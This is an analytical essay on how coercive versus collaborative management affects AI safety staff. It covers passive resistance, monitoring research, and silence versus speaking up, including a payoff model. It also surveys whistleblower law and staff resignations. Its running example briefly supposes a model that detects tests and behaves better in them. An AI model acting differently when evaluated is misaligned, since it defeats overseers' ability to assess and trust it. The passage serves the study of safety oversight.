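NASA's managers were under pressure to finish a stage of the International Space Station by February 2004. They had come to treat foam strikes as a maintenance matter because foam had hit shuttles on earlier flights without causing a disaster. The board found that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when the usual rule required proof that it was safe. This had happened before in 1986, when, as Kroll and colleagues recount, a few engineers repeatedly warned against launching the shuttle Challenger in cold weather, but pressure at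 NASA and its contractor outweighed their warnings.

Rocha stopped pressing his concern because his request was refused without a good explanation and he had a strong sense of rank, not because anyone threatened him. Columbia is therefore better evidence for explaining decisions than against punishment. It also shows the limits of encouraging people to speak up, since NASA already had signs on its walls doing so. Kroll and colleagues argue that permission to raise a concern makes little difference unless the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat the concern as decisive. After the accident, NASA routinely inspected the shuttle's heat shield in orbit, so engineers no longer had to persuade managers to approve an inspection.

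Fear of retaliation was more prominent at Boeing. Kroll and colleagues write that business pressure led the company to suppress safety work on a new system in its 737 MAX, and that pilots didn't learn of important differences between this system and the version in a military aircraft. Two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Congress then ordered a review of Boeing's safety culture, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published the expert panel's report in February 2024. The panel found a disconnect on safety between senior managers and other employees, and that some staff doubted the company's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation.

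Some Boeing staff had a job much like an AI evaluator's, because they checked aircraft on the regulator's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries. The panel thought Boeing's reorganisation of their management left fewer opportunities to interfere with them, but found that retaliation was still possible, particularly through pay and the ranking that decides who is furloughed first.

A weakness of both investigations is that they examined organisations after a disaster. Managers elsewhere refuse engineers' requests every day without anyone dying, and neither inquiry counted those cases. The investigations can therefore show how a warning gets lost, but not how much more often this happens under coercive managers.

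Safety staff at an AI developer have some legal duties to point to, but no agreed standard for how safe a model must be. A Boeing engineer, by contrast, could appeal to detailed certification standards and a regulator with the power to ground the aircraft. NASA largely supervised itself, but under its own specifications, the shuttle was not supposed to shed debris that could endanger the crew. At an AI developer, the employer has usually set the safety threshold itself, and safety staff often have to argue about where it should lie as well as whether the model has crossed it.

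Coercion is more dangerous at an AI developer because fewer people outside the company can catch a concern that a manager has suppressed. Disagreement is also harder to interpret. When Boeing's managers overruled an engineer who cited a certification rule, an inspector could look up the rule, but when an AI developer overrules an evaluator who thinks the threshold is too high, either of them could be right.

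## Whether coercion causes passive resistance and departures

A safety team that resents its manager can follow every instruction and still do bad work. Supporters of collaborative management see this as the main danger of coercion, but it is hard to test because researchers, like managers, usually can't observe withheld effort. In laboratory games, some people gave less when a manager chose to control them. Most studies of real workplaces ask employees how they feel about their jobs, and far fewer measure how much effort they withhold.

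### Forms of passive resistance

In a safety team, passive resistance would probably look like one of these:

- Tests done to the letter: an engineer completes every task in the plan and ignores anything odd in the results.
- Doubts left out of reports: she gives the correct score but omits her suspicion that the model knew it was in a test.
- Slow cooperation: an outside evaluator asks for transcripts, and she sends them nine days later without the notes that explain them.
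- Moves to harmless projects: she switches to a respectable, publishable subject that has no bearing on any release.

All four have innocent explanations. Reasoned dissent is the easiest to recognise, because the dissenter tells somebody. An engineer who writes to her manager to explain why she thinks the last four expert sessions aren't worth running is disagreeing openly, even if she is wrong.

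Overload is harder to tell apart from resistance. An overloaded engineer drops whatever seems least urgent, whoever asked for it, and returns to it when she has time. A resentful engineer's effort depends more on who is asking. She might take days over an evaluation for her manager, then spend a weekend helping a friend with his. If the cause is a lack of resources, there should be a history of denied requests for chips or access.

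A manager can change one thing at a time to learn why her team has stopped investigating odd results. If she takes a project away and people start investigating again, they were probably too busy. If nothing changes, they may be resentful, or they may have concluded that nobody acts on what they find. These two problems need different remedies, because a friendlier manager can do little for people whose findings executives have repeatedly ignored.

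She should also be careful about accusing anyone. An engineer who works late every night and hears that her manager suspects her of slacking will have a new grievance.

### What eight extra probes are worth

Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw, and the tests that the company requires have an even chance of finding it. Engineers can also try probes of their own, each with an independent 10% chance of finding the flaw. If they run n of these, the team's chance of finding it is

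1 − 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ

A team that runs no extra probes finds the flaw 50% of the time and a team that runs eight finds it about 78%, but both hand in the same completed checklist.

Their results won't show the difference quickly either. If each team tests four flawed models, there is about a 30% chance that the team doing the minimum finds at least as many flaws as the other team. The manager also doesn't know how many flaws there were to find.

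If she added eight probes to the checklist, the team would run eight, but a resentful team could pick easy ones. If each had only a 2% chance of finding the flaw, the team's overall chance of finding it would be about 57%, not much better than before.

The example probably exaggerates the value of voluntary effort, because people who work together tend to have the same blind spots. If all eight probes were versions of one idea and succeeded or failed together, they would raise detection only to 55%. Coercion is also unlikely to stop all the extra work. If it reduced the number of independent probes from eight to six, detection would fall from 78% to 73%. That loss still matters when the flaw could kill people, but it is much smaller than in the first comparison. The size of the loss therefore depends largely on how much effort people withdraw, and most of the evidence on that comes from other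 jobs.

### Supportive managers and committed staff

The largest body of field evidence concerns what psychologists call leader autonomy support. Managers who provide it take an interest in how employees see things, give them choices and a say, and avoid using rewards or penalties to motivate them. *Leader autonomy support in the workplace* (Slemp, Kern and colleagues, 2018) pooled 83 samples, covering 32,870 people, from studies that compared employees' ratings of their managers with how those employees felt and worked.

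Their results are correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no association. If two traits both follow a bell curve, someone above average on one has a 50% chance of being above average on the other when the correlation is 0, about 55% when it is 0.15, and about 67% when it is 0.5.

| Outcome | Correlation with autonomy support |
|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 0.56 |
| Commitment to the organisation | 0.52 |
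| Proactive behaviour | 0.39 |
| Engagement in the work | 0.33 |
| Performance, rated by the employee | 0.35 |
| Performance, measured in other ways | 0.15 |

The associations are strong for attitudes and weak for performance, whether rated by supervisors or colleagues or measured objectively. Proactive behaviour, such as asking for feedback or reshaping one's own job, is probably the closest to running a probe nobody requested, but its association is based on only four samples with 1,146 people. "Commitment to the organisation" mostly means attachment to the employer, not effort beyond what anyone can check. A safety researcher could be devoted to the work but fairly indifferent to the company.

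These correlations don't show that supportive management causes commitment. Most of the studies measured everything at a single point in time, and Slemp and colleagues acknowledge that motivated employees may lead their managers to become more supportive. Nearly all the measures were also self-reports. Someone in a good mood may praise both her boss and her job, which would create a correlation even if the boss had no effect. This may be why the correlation with performance falls by more than half when someone other than the employee rates performance.

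A more important gap for coercion is that most of the studies didn't measure threats or punishment. A manager who offers little support may be busy or distant rather than coercive, so the correlation of 0.52 for support doesn't show that coercion reduces commitment by a similar amount. Slemp and colleagues call for more research on controlling leaders.

In two experiments, companies trained managers to be more supportive. Employees in one were more engaged and more willingly motivated after five weeks, and those in the other became more trusting and more satisfied. These experiments are better evidence that management style has an effect, but both samples were small, and neither result shows whether employees worked harder when nobody was looking.

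In the meta-analysis, support from senior leaders was about as closely associated with employees' psychological needs as support from direct supervisors. The comparison is weak because only three to six samples covered senior leaders, but it fits the suspicion that a kind team leader can't fully make up for a coercive executive.

### What monitoring does to people

Researchers have directly studied surveillance, one part of coercive oversight. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) pooled 73 samples totaling 17,512 people. Some studies compared monitored people with unmonitored ones, and others compared different kinds of monitoring.

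Monitored people were more stressed, with a correlation of 0.19, whatever the reason for the monitoring. The average correlation between monitoring and commitment was −0.10, but the plausible range ran from −0.37 to 0.18, so monitoring might harm commitment considerably or even help it a little. For "contextual performance", such as helping colleagues beyond one's formal duties, the average correlation across nine samples was almost exactly zero, where a supporter of collaborative management would have expected a negative one.

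This conference paper also found a small positive correlation (0.11) between monitoring and task performance. The later journal version found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, so the earlier result is a poor argument for more monitoring.

The stated purpose of monitoring seemed to matter. Monitoring had a correlation of 0.20 with task performance when the stated purpose was safety or record-keeping, and −0.05 when employers gave no purpose. The plausible ranges overlap slightly, so the difference may be partly chance. Ravid and colleagues also found that people had better attitudes when monitoring was more transparent and less invasive. Access logs at an AI developer could plausibly count as safety monitoring if someone tells staff what the logs are for.

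*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) is a separate meta-analysis of 70 samples. It also covers counterproductive behaviour, which includes working less than agreed and wasting the employer's resources, so it is fairly close to passive resistance. Employers often introduce monitoring to prevent such behaviour, but it was slightly more common among monitored employees (a correlation of 0.09). Performance showed no association with monitoring (−0.01).

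A correlation of 0.09 means that monitored employees are very slightly more likely than unmonitored ones to behave badly. It doesn't show that monitoring is the cause, because employers may install monitoring where people already misbehave. The average may also hide larger effects in some workplaces. Siegel and colleagues found signs that performance targets and feedback worsened the effects on satisfaction and stress, and that laboratory studies understate some of the effects in real jobs. But much of the field research comes from call centres, where the work is standardised and a company can measure most of it. The two meta-analyses presumably drew on many of the same studies, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

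### Does monitoring make people break rules?

*Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2022) describes a survey of more than 100 American employees. Those who were monitored were substantially more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, steal equipment and work slowly on purpose. Since a company might monitor people because they steal, the researchers then ran an experiment to test whether monitoring causes rule-breaking. They gave 200 employees a series of tasks and a chance to cheat, and told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance. That half cheated more than the others.

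Monitored people were more inclined to say that whoever oversaw the surveillance was responsible for their behaviour. Thiel and colleagues think this loosened their moral standards, an explanation that has little to do with anger. In a safety team, an engineer who knows that software checks her logs might come to feel that anything the software doesn't flag is somebody else's problem, and stop looking closely even if she is fond of her manager.

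Monitored participants cheated less if the person running the session treated them respectfully and paid them the reward they had expected. So a company that needs to monitor its staff can limit the damage by treating them fairly.

The article gives no effect sizes, and doing tasks for strangers for an hour or so is very different from a career in AI safety. Once the kind of check is taken into account, I see no contradiction between this result and the experiment on telephone fundraisers, some of whom cheated more when the company appeared to check less.

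The fundraisers' employer was checking for one kind of cheating that was easy to catch. Thiel and colleagues accept that monitoring can deter specific misconduct of this sort, such as theft by restaurant workers. Problems arise when the employer also depends on behaviour that monitoring doesn't capture, such as most of the judgement in an evaluation.

Some evidence favors closer control. Bhave (2014), in *The Invisible Eye*, found that more frequent electronic monitoring went with better task performance in field studies. *The Unintended Consequences of Empowering Leadership* combines a field study with a laboratory experiment and finds that people whose leaders gave them more power felt more powerful and broke more rules, to a degree that depended on how much they cared about others. An AI developer that gives its safety staff more freedom therefore still needs a two-person rule on copying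 its models.

### Distrust in coal mines

The most detailed account of how people quietly defeat safety rules is *A Cluster of Mistrust* (Gunningham and Sinclair, 2011), which compared ten Australian coal mines belonging to three companies. To choose them, the study ranked each company's mines on five years of injury, incident, compensation and audit data, then took mines from the top and bottom. It drew on 120 interviews at the mines, about half with managers and half with workers.

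At one mine, workers had to fill in a safety card at the start of each shift and before each new job, so that they would think about the hazards. Miners admitted that they commonly took a week's worth of cards home and filled them in before they knew what the jobs would involve. The cards would have looked in order, as would the checklist of an AI safety team that runs no probes beyond those on the list.

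This may not have been passive resistance. The miners said that management gave them neither proper training nor time for the cards, and got angry at them for stopping work to fill one in, which sounds like overload. But many also believed that the real purpose of safety initiatives was to protect management, which sounds more like the workers in Adler and Borys's study who signed procedures nobody had explained. Probably both explanations are true, and extra time alone would not have persuaded the miners to take the cards seriously.

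Workers at another mine didn't report "micro-sleeps" (nodding off for a moment while operating heavy machinery) because they feared losing their jobs, even though the mine had a "no-blame" policy for reporting incidents.

Gunningham and Sinclair traced much of the distrust to particular events. One mine had cut jobs by making all its workers reapply for their positions. At two others, managers had crossed picket lines to dig coal. Workers remained hostile for years. Where nobody rebuilt trust, they were suspicious of even sincere safety initiatives and found ways around electronic monitoring. If AI safety staff react similarly, a single coercive episode could reduce cooperation long after the manager responsible has left.

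Frequent changes of management seemed to make things worse. Four of the five low-ranked mines had a high turnover of senior managers, and workers who fell out with one could wait for the next. AI developers also reorganise often. However, miners often stayed in the same job for decades, while a safety researcher can usually find another employer, so she has less reason to stay and resist until her boss leaves.

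The comparison has some strengths. Mines in the same company shared a corporate approach and safety systems, so those can't easily explain why one did well and another badly. In *The Impact of Safety Culture on Systemic Risk Management* (Gunningham and Sinclair, 2017), the same researchers considered and rejected technology, the physical environment and management systems as explanations for such differences.

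But the researchers didn't assign managers to mines at random. A mine where people keep getting hurt will probably become distrustful, whatever its managers were like to begin with. The researchers also picked the best and worst mines and left out the middle, which makes any association look stronger than it would across the whole industry. And Australian coal mining has a long, bitter history of strikes and lockouts that AI safety teams don't share. The study is good evidence of what distrust can do to a safety procedure, but it gives no reliable estimate of how often this happens.

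### How a developer could test it

Of these studies, the experiments support the strongest causal claims, because participants were randomly assigned to be monitored or not, so the two groups should have been alike in other ways. Surveys and comparisons between workplaces can't rule out that bad work leads to strict management. Following the same people over time helps a little, since it shows which came first, but a third factor, such as a tight deadline, could still cause both.

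An AI developer could run a better test on its own staff by introducing a new monitoring scheme in a randomly chosen half of its teams and planting known flaws that the required tests would sometimes miss. If the scheme cut detection from 78% to 50%, about 40 planted flaws in each group would usually be enough to show the drop. If it cut detection from 78% to 73%, the developer would need more than 1,000 in each group, and more still if people in the same team tend to miss the same flaws.

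Few safety teams could run a trial of that size. If a developer ran a small trial and found no difference, it would have ruled out a severe effect on effort, but not a moderate one.

### Earlier interviews with responsible-AI staff

Before safety teams at AI developers attracted much attention, several researchers interviewed people who worked on the ethics of AI and other software. These interviews are now mostly of historical interest, because many of the interviewees worked on fairness or privacy in ordinary products, without the share awards or secrecy about unreleased models that safety staff have today.

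*Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (Rakova et al., 2021) described companies that often dealt with ethical problems only after outside pressure. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali et al., 2023) found that ethics staff struggled to get attention in companies focused on product launches and measurable targets. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships these staff relied on, and people who raised problems took a personal risk.

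Neither study isolates the effect of coercive managers. Most of these obstacles would frustrate an ethics team even under a pleasant manager, which supports the view that incentives and authority matter more than management style. The personal risk is closer to coercion, although people can feel at risk even if no one has threatened them.

Widder and colleagues, in *It's About Power* (2023), surveyed 115 people who worked on software and interviewed 21. Their concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist. A manager can fix a bug or explain why it has to wait, but can do little for an engineer who thinks nobody should be building the product.

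### What resignations can show

The same distinction matters when safety staff resign. Some leave because they object to how the company treats them or their findings, and others because they object to building the technology at all. Only the first kind of resignation is direct evidence about management.

Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter. He wrote that the world was in peril from several connected crises, including AI, and that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and in the organisation, how hard it was to let values govern actions. This is partly a complaint about the company, but he described a general pressure to set aside what matters and didn't accuse a manager of threatening him, so his resignation is hard to count as a case of coercion.

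NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic that September before his equity vested and warned that AI could kill all humans. Since his warning was about the technology, better explanations of company rules would hardly have been enough to keep him, but a more considerate manager could perhaps have done so by convincing him that his work was making disaster less likely. His departure also shows that unvested shares don't keep everyone from leaving, though we can't tell from one case how many people they do keep.

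David Robinson published an essay in The Atlantic when he left OpenAI in October 2026. When reading any leaver's account, including this one, it helps to ask whether the objection would disappear under a different manager, at a different developer, or only if nobody built such systems. The person's next job can help answer this. Jan Leike joined Anthropic after leaving OpenAI's Superalignment team, so his objections evidently didn't apply to every developer. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026 didn't choose to leave, so their case can't show that coercion makes people resign.

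Public resignations are also a badly skewed sample of departures. Suppose 100 safety staff leave, 60 for better offers, 30 because of their managers and 10 because they have come to oppose the technology. Those with better offers say nothing in public. Three of the 30 who left because of their managers speak out, since the rest want a good reference or fear a dispute. Five of the 10 who oppose the technology speak out, because warning people is part of why they left. The public could easily conclude that management is the smaller problem, even though it drove out three times as many people.

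The bias could also run the other way. Angry people may be keener to talk than people who have quietly lost faith in the project, and journalists may prefer a story about a bullying boss. Either way, we can't tell from the number of public resignations how many people left for each reason.

Surveys of ordinary employees avoid some of this bias because they include people who keep quiet. Across nine samples totaling 3,057 people, Slemp and colleagues found a correlation of −0.40 between supportive management and wanting to leave. This is one of their stronger results, but people who want to leave may still stay, especially if leaving means losing $2 million in unvested shares.

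A developer could learn more by using its records to compare how many people left each manager, including those who left without explanation, and by having someone outside the company interview those who left. It would still need to look at the people who stayed. If resentful engineers stay another year because the share price is rising, resignations will fall while quiet resistance grows, and an executive who watches only resignations will think morale has improved.

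## What decides whether a safety researcher raises a concern

Suppose a safety researcher at an AI developer suspects that a new model can tell tests from real use and behaves better in the tests. She isn't sure, and nobody has broken a law. She can say nothing, tell her manager, or go to a regulator, a politician or a journalist.

Research on why employees stay silent, most of it from hospitals, factories and offices, suggests two main reasons a safety researcher might not raise a concern. She may fear that speaking up will have bad consequences for her, or she may believe that it won't change anything, a belief known in this research as futility. These need different remedies, because a promise not to punish anyone does little to encourage a researcher who expects her manager to ignore the warning.

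### Fear, futility and unspoken rules

Amy Edmondson, a management researcher at Harvard, expected well-led hospital teams to make fewer mistakes with drugs. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), she compared eight hospital units and found that the better-led ones recorded more. A second researcher, who didn't know the error rates, observed the units and interviewed their staff. Nurses in units with many recorded errors tended to discuss them openly, while nurses in units with few were more likely to expect trouble for admitting one. The better-led teams probably reported more of their errors rather than making more.

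Eight units are too few to settle much, but an executive who counts the concerns her safety staff raise has the same problem interpreting the number. A year with few concerns could mean that little went wrong or that staff didn't want to report what did.

Edmondson defined psychological safety as a team's shared belief that its members can take risks with one another, such as admitting a mistake or asking a basic question. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), she measured it in 51 teams at a manufacturing company by asking members questions such as whether the team held mistakes against people. Teams with more psychological safety sought feedback and discussed errors more often, which seemed to explain why observers rated their performance higher. Teams whose leaders coached and supported them felt safer. However, Edmondson didn't assign leaders to teams,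 so the coaching and support may not have caused the difference, and success may also make a team feel safe.

For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees in industries such as consulting, finance and pharmaceuticals. Of these, 85% recalled at least one important issue they had felt unable to raise with a boss. Their reasons included fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer (30%), fear of damaging a relationship (27.5%), a belief that speaking up would be futile (25%), and fear of punishment, such as losing a promotion (22.5%).

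Only three people separate the first reason from the last in a sample of 40, so the ranking means little. But the interviews do suggest that people fear more than formal punishment. Colleagues may find someone tiresome for raising a concern, and a company can't forbid that the way it can forbid managers to dismiss her.

James Detert and Edmondson found that people also follow rules nobody has told them. *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011) describes four studies, starting with interviews with about 190 employees of a multinational technology company. Five beliefs came up repeatedly. In a safety team, they might take these forms:

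- My manager designed this evaluation, so he will take criticism of it personally.
- I shouldn't raise a problem until I have solid data or a solution.
- I shouldn't go over my manager's head.
- I shouldn't make him look bad in front of other people.
- People who speak up damage their careers.

In later surveys, people who held these beliefs more strongly also reported more silence, even after Detert and Edmondson controlled for other known influences on silence. Since both measures were people's own reports, the surveys can't prove that one causes the other. But the idea that these beliefs cause silence fits Rodney Rocha's reluctance to bypass the chain of command at NASA.

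People probably learn many of these rules in earlier jobs or at school, so a manager's team can be silent even if she has never threatened anyone. She may have to ask for bad news and visibly reward the first person who brings it. For safety research, the rule about solid data is probably the most harmful, because the first evidence of a new danger is rarely solid.

### A model of the choice

A simple model compares the researcher's options. Let V be what it is worth to her that someone acts on the concern, a the chance that someone does, L what she loses if the company punishes her, and p the chance that it does. Speaking up is then worth

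aV − pL

and silence is worth nothing. Let L be 100. Inside a coercive firm, the chance of action is 10% and the chance of punishment is 20%. Inside a collaborative one, they are 40% and 2%. If she goes outside, they are 30% and 60%, whichever firm she works for.

For a concern worth 50, telling the coercive manager comes to 0.1 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 = −15. The other results are:

| Option | Concern worth 50 | Concern worth 500 |
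|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Tell a coercive manager | −15 | 30 |
| Tell a collaborative manager | 18 | 198 |
| Go outside | −45 | 90 |

A researcher with a collaborative manager reports both small and large concerns. In a coercive firm, she keeps small concerns to herself and takes large ones outside the company, because she gains more from that than from telling her manager. The firm's executives might therefore hear of no problems for a year and then learn about a serious one from a newspaper.

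With these numbers, a researcher in the coercive firm mentions a concern only if it is worth more than 200 to her, compared with 5 in the collaborative firm. This difference matters most when she is unsure whether the problem is real. Suppose fixing it would be worth 1,000 to her if it is. She has no reason to speak in the coercive firm until she is 20% sure, while 0.5% is enough in the collaborative firm. The collaborative manager can therefore start investigating while the evidence is weak, when the problem may be easier to fix.

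She could also tell her manager first and go outside only if he does nothing. For the large concern in the coercive firm, this is worth 30 + 0.9 × 90 = 111, which is better than going straight outside. But this assumes that telling him doesn't make going outside riskier. If her complaint made her the obvious suspect and raised the chance of being punished for going outside from 60% to 85%, telling him first would be worth only about 88. She would then do slightly better to go straight outside, and her manager would get no chance to fix the problem.

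In the model, fear of punishment and the expectation of being ignored have different effects. Suppose the coercive firm stops punishing people but still acts on only 10% of concerns. Raising the small concern is now worth 5, so she mentions it. Raising the large one is worth 50, still less than the 90 she would get from going outside. If the firm instead acts on 40% of concerns but punishes as often as before, raising the small concern is worth 0, but raising the large one is worth 180, so she has good reason to keep it inside the firm. A company that only promises not to retaliate may therefore hear more minor concerns while its staff still take major ones to the press.

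Staff learn partly from their own experience how often managers act on concerns. Acting on a concern here includes investigating it properly, even if the release goes ahead. Suppose a researcher initially thinks her firm is equally likely to act on 40% of concerns or on 10%, so she expects action 25% of the time. If managers don't act on her first three warnings and she reasons consistently, her estimate will fall to about 17%. A manager can slow this decline by explaining why he rejected a warning, because a reasoned refusal shows that somebody considered it.

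A firm where people mention anything worth more than 5 may receive too many trivial concerns. Managers who have to read ten times as many reports may act on a smaller share of them. The collaborative firm's 40% therefore depends on having someone who can sort the reports quickly and well.

These probabilities are invented, and few people make this calculation. Some researchers would speak up whatever the consequences because they feel morally obliged to, and others would find even a polite disagreement with a manager unbearable. The decision also depends on what the researcher believes p to be, and she often has little to base that belief on. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal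 had nothing to do with the concerns she raised and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Colleagues who can't tell which account is right may still raise their estimate of p.

### Channels inside the companies

OpenAI (2026) published a revised Raising Concerns Policy in January. Staff can raise concerns with their manager, human resources, or the compliance or legal teams. Since April 2024, they have also had an "Integrity Line", which takes anonymous reports at any hour. The policy prohibits harassment and retaliation against people who raise concerns, including concerns about AI safety. It also recognises their right to report to government agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, and California's attorney general. Current and former employees must keep trade secrets confidential except when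 making such protected reports.

OpenAI's compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of potential violations of law or policy, and some reports reach the board's audit committee. The company's announcement doesn't explain who would handle a concern that involves no violation, such as a suspicion that a model behaves better in tests, or whether the person who raised it would hear back. The policy therefore addresses the fear of speaking up more directly than the belief that speaking up is futile.

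*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the written safety policies of 12 developers on 65 criteria, including "speak-up culture". Anthropic and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, shared the top score of 90% on that criterion. Anthropic's policy promised staff an anonymous way to tell the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the policy, that the company wasn't following it. It also promised protection from retaliation and a route to the board for complaints about that officer's own conduct. Anthropic was the only one of the 12 to say it wouldn't impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. It has since issued a new version of the policy, so the wording may have changed.

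Microsoft and xAI scored 75%. The other eight, including Google DeepMind, scored far lower, nearly all of them 10% or less. OpenAI got 25% because its safety framework referred to a whistleblower policy but didn't commit the company to non-retaliation. Google DeepMind's staff are covered by Google's general code of conduct, which prohibits retaliation against workers who report possible violations, so a low score doesn't mean that they have no channel for raising concerns. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scores measure what companies have written in these documents, not what they do. A written policy doesn't guarantee that workers will report problems, since the mine where workers hid their micro-sleeps also had a no-blame policy.

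Anthropic's anonymous channel, as the policy described it, was for reporting breaches of the company's own rules. Researchers who think the rules are too weak, or evaluators who think a threshold is in the wrong place, have no breach to report. They would have to rely on ordinary conversation with their managers, where management style matters most.

### The law when nobody has broken one

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. They also said ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because those laws protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks the signatories feared weren't illegal yet. Six of the 13 signed anonymously.

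The letter asked companies to accept four principles: no agreements that forbid criticism over risks; an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation; a culture of open criticism; and no retaliation against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. The last is the most contentious because the employee would decide when the other routes had failed. The signatories accepted that companies could still protect trade secrets.

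Some laws now cover dangers that aren't illegal, but none covers all of them.

| Law | Status | Protection if no law was broken | Whom staff can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Yes, if the danger is catastrophic | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Pending in November 2026 | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific and the company responded badly | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers |
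| EU whistleblower directive and AI Act | In force | Generally no, but a suspected or likely breach is enough | The employer, authorities, and the public in limited cases |

California's law protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which covers safety staff but not contractors or most other employees. To be protected, they need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities create a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law's transparency rules. The threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion of damage, so a researcher's concern that a flawed model would kill 20 people wouldn't meet it. Sayidali and colleagues object that this threshold is too high.

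SB 53 also partly addresses the sense that reporting is futile. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel, send the person who reported a monthly update on the investigation, and inform officers and directors about reports at least quarterly. A developer could send the updates without acting on the report, but it would have a record of its inaction.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would go further. Republican Chuck Grassley introduced the bill that May with five senators from both parties. It would protect employees who report violations of federal law or failures to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. An employee who suffered retaliation would have to show only that her report contributed to the retaliation, and could win reinstatement and double back pay.

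Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but find several gaps in it. They object mainly to the words "failure to appropriately respond", which require the employee to prove both that there was a danger and that the company responded inadequately. The company can point to almost any response in its defence. If our researcher reported her suspicion about the model and her manager commissioned a brief review that found nothing, she might lose her protection before she had told anyone else.

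The bill also doesn't cover people at many outside evaluators, because they don't work for the developer. It doesn't protect disclosures to the public either, so it wouldn't help the sources for most newspaper stories about AI developers. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting public disclosure when other routes have failed or the danger is imminent.

It is also unclear what the bill would do about shares. Suppose a researcher with a salary of $300,000 loses her job and wins her case a year later. Double back pay on her salary would be $600,000, much less than the $2 million in unvested shares she might have forfeited. Reinstatement or compensation might restore the shares, but Gitau and colleagues say that case law on unvested equity is unsettled. If she doesn't know whether a court would restore them, she has to treat them as at risk.

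Protection that comes after a court case may also be too late to change a researcher's decision. Sayidali and colleagues cite a report by Congress's audit office, which found that sweeping confidentiality agreements discourage reports even when no court would enforce them, because employees don't know this. The SEC penalises companies for imposing such agreements, whether or not they have silenced anyone, and in one case the penalty was $18 million. The AI bill has no similar rule. The two articles share three writers, including Karl Koch, who runs an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers. The writers are therefore advocates, but readers can check these criticisms against the bill's text.

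In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. He and Chris Coons, a Democrat, had also proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reported on 5 November that the whistleblower bill was still pending. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats won both houses in November's elections and many have promised to investigate technology companies, but it isn't yet clear what they will do about AI.

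The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who reasonably believe they are reporting a breach of certain EU laws, including one that is only likely to happen. The AI Act extends this protection to reports of breaches of the act itself. Since the act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, an employee can often report an ignored danger as a possible breach, but not a danger that the company properly assessed and decided to accept. The directive also requires most employers with 50 or more workers to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. It protects people who go public if earlier reports brought no suitable action in time, or if the danger to the public is imminent or obvious.

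Since the late 1990s, British law has protected workers who report a likely danger to someone's health or safety, whether or not anyone has broken the law. Google DeepMind is based in London, so its staff there can rely on this protection, but a researcher in San Francisco probably can't.

In the model, a law that halved the chance of being punished for taking a concern outside the firm, from 60% to 30%, would raise the value of doing so with the large concern from 90 to 120. Researchers in the coercive firm would also take concerns worth as little as 100 outside. The law would change nothing in the collaborative firm, because telling the manager is still worth 198. An executive who dislikes whistleblower laws because they encourage leaks could therefore reduce her firm's risk of leaks by making it worthwhile for researchers to raise concerns internally.

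### What happened to people who spoke up

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which Koch founded, reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22. In six of these, the insider's name is known, and in the other 16, people spoke anonymously to journalists. The named cases cover big technology companies as well as AI developers, and few of these people were safety staff in the narrow sense.

All six tried internal channels first, as the model predicts when telling a manager doesn't make going outside the company much riskier. Jack Poulson, for example, spent about a month asking Google to explain a censored search engine it was building for China, and then resigned. According to AIWI, the company changed something in every case. Google dropped the search engine, and Microsoft updated some safety features of an image generator after Shane Jones complained to regulators and the Senate about its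 violent and sexual pictures.

People who complained and achieved nothing are less likely to appear on such a list, so it isn't evidence that speaking up usually works. AIWI also didn't ask the companies for their side, and it usually credits a whistleblower with contributing to a change rather than causing it.

The personal consequences were mixed. Three of the six founded organisations that work on AI accountability, and one still works for the company he or she complained about. Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, risked about $2 million in equity, or 85% of his family's wealth, and now runs a research organisation. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two court cases and about £10,000 but remains out of work.

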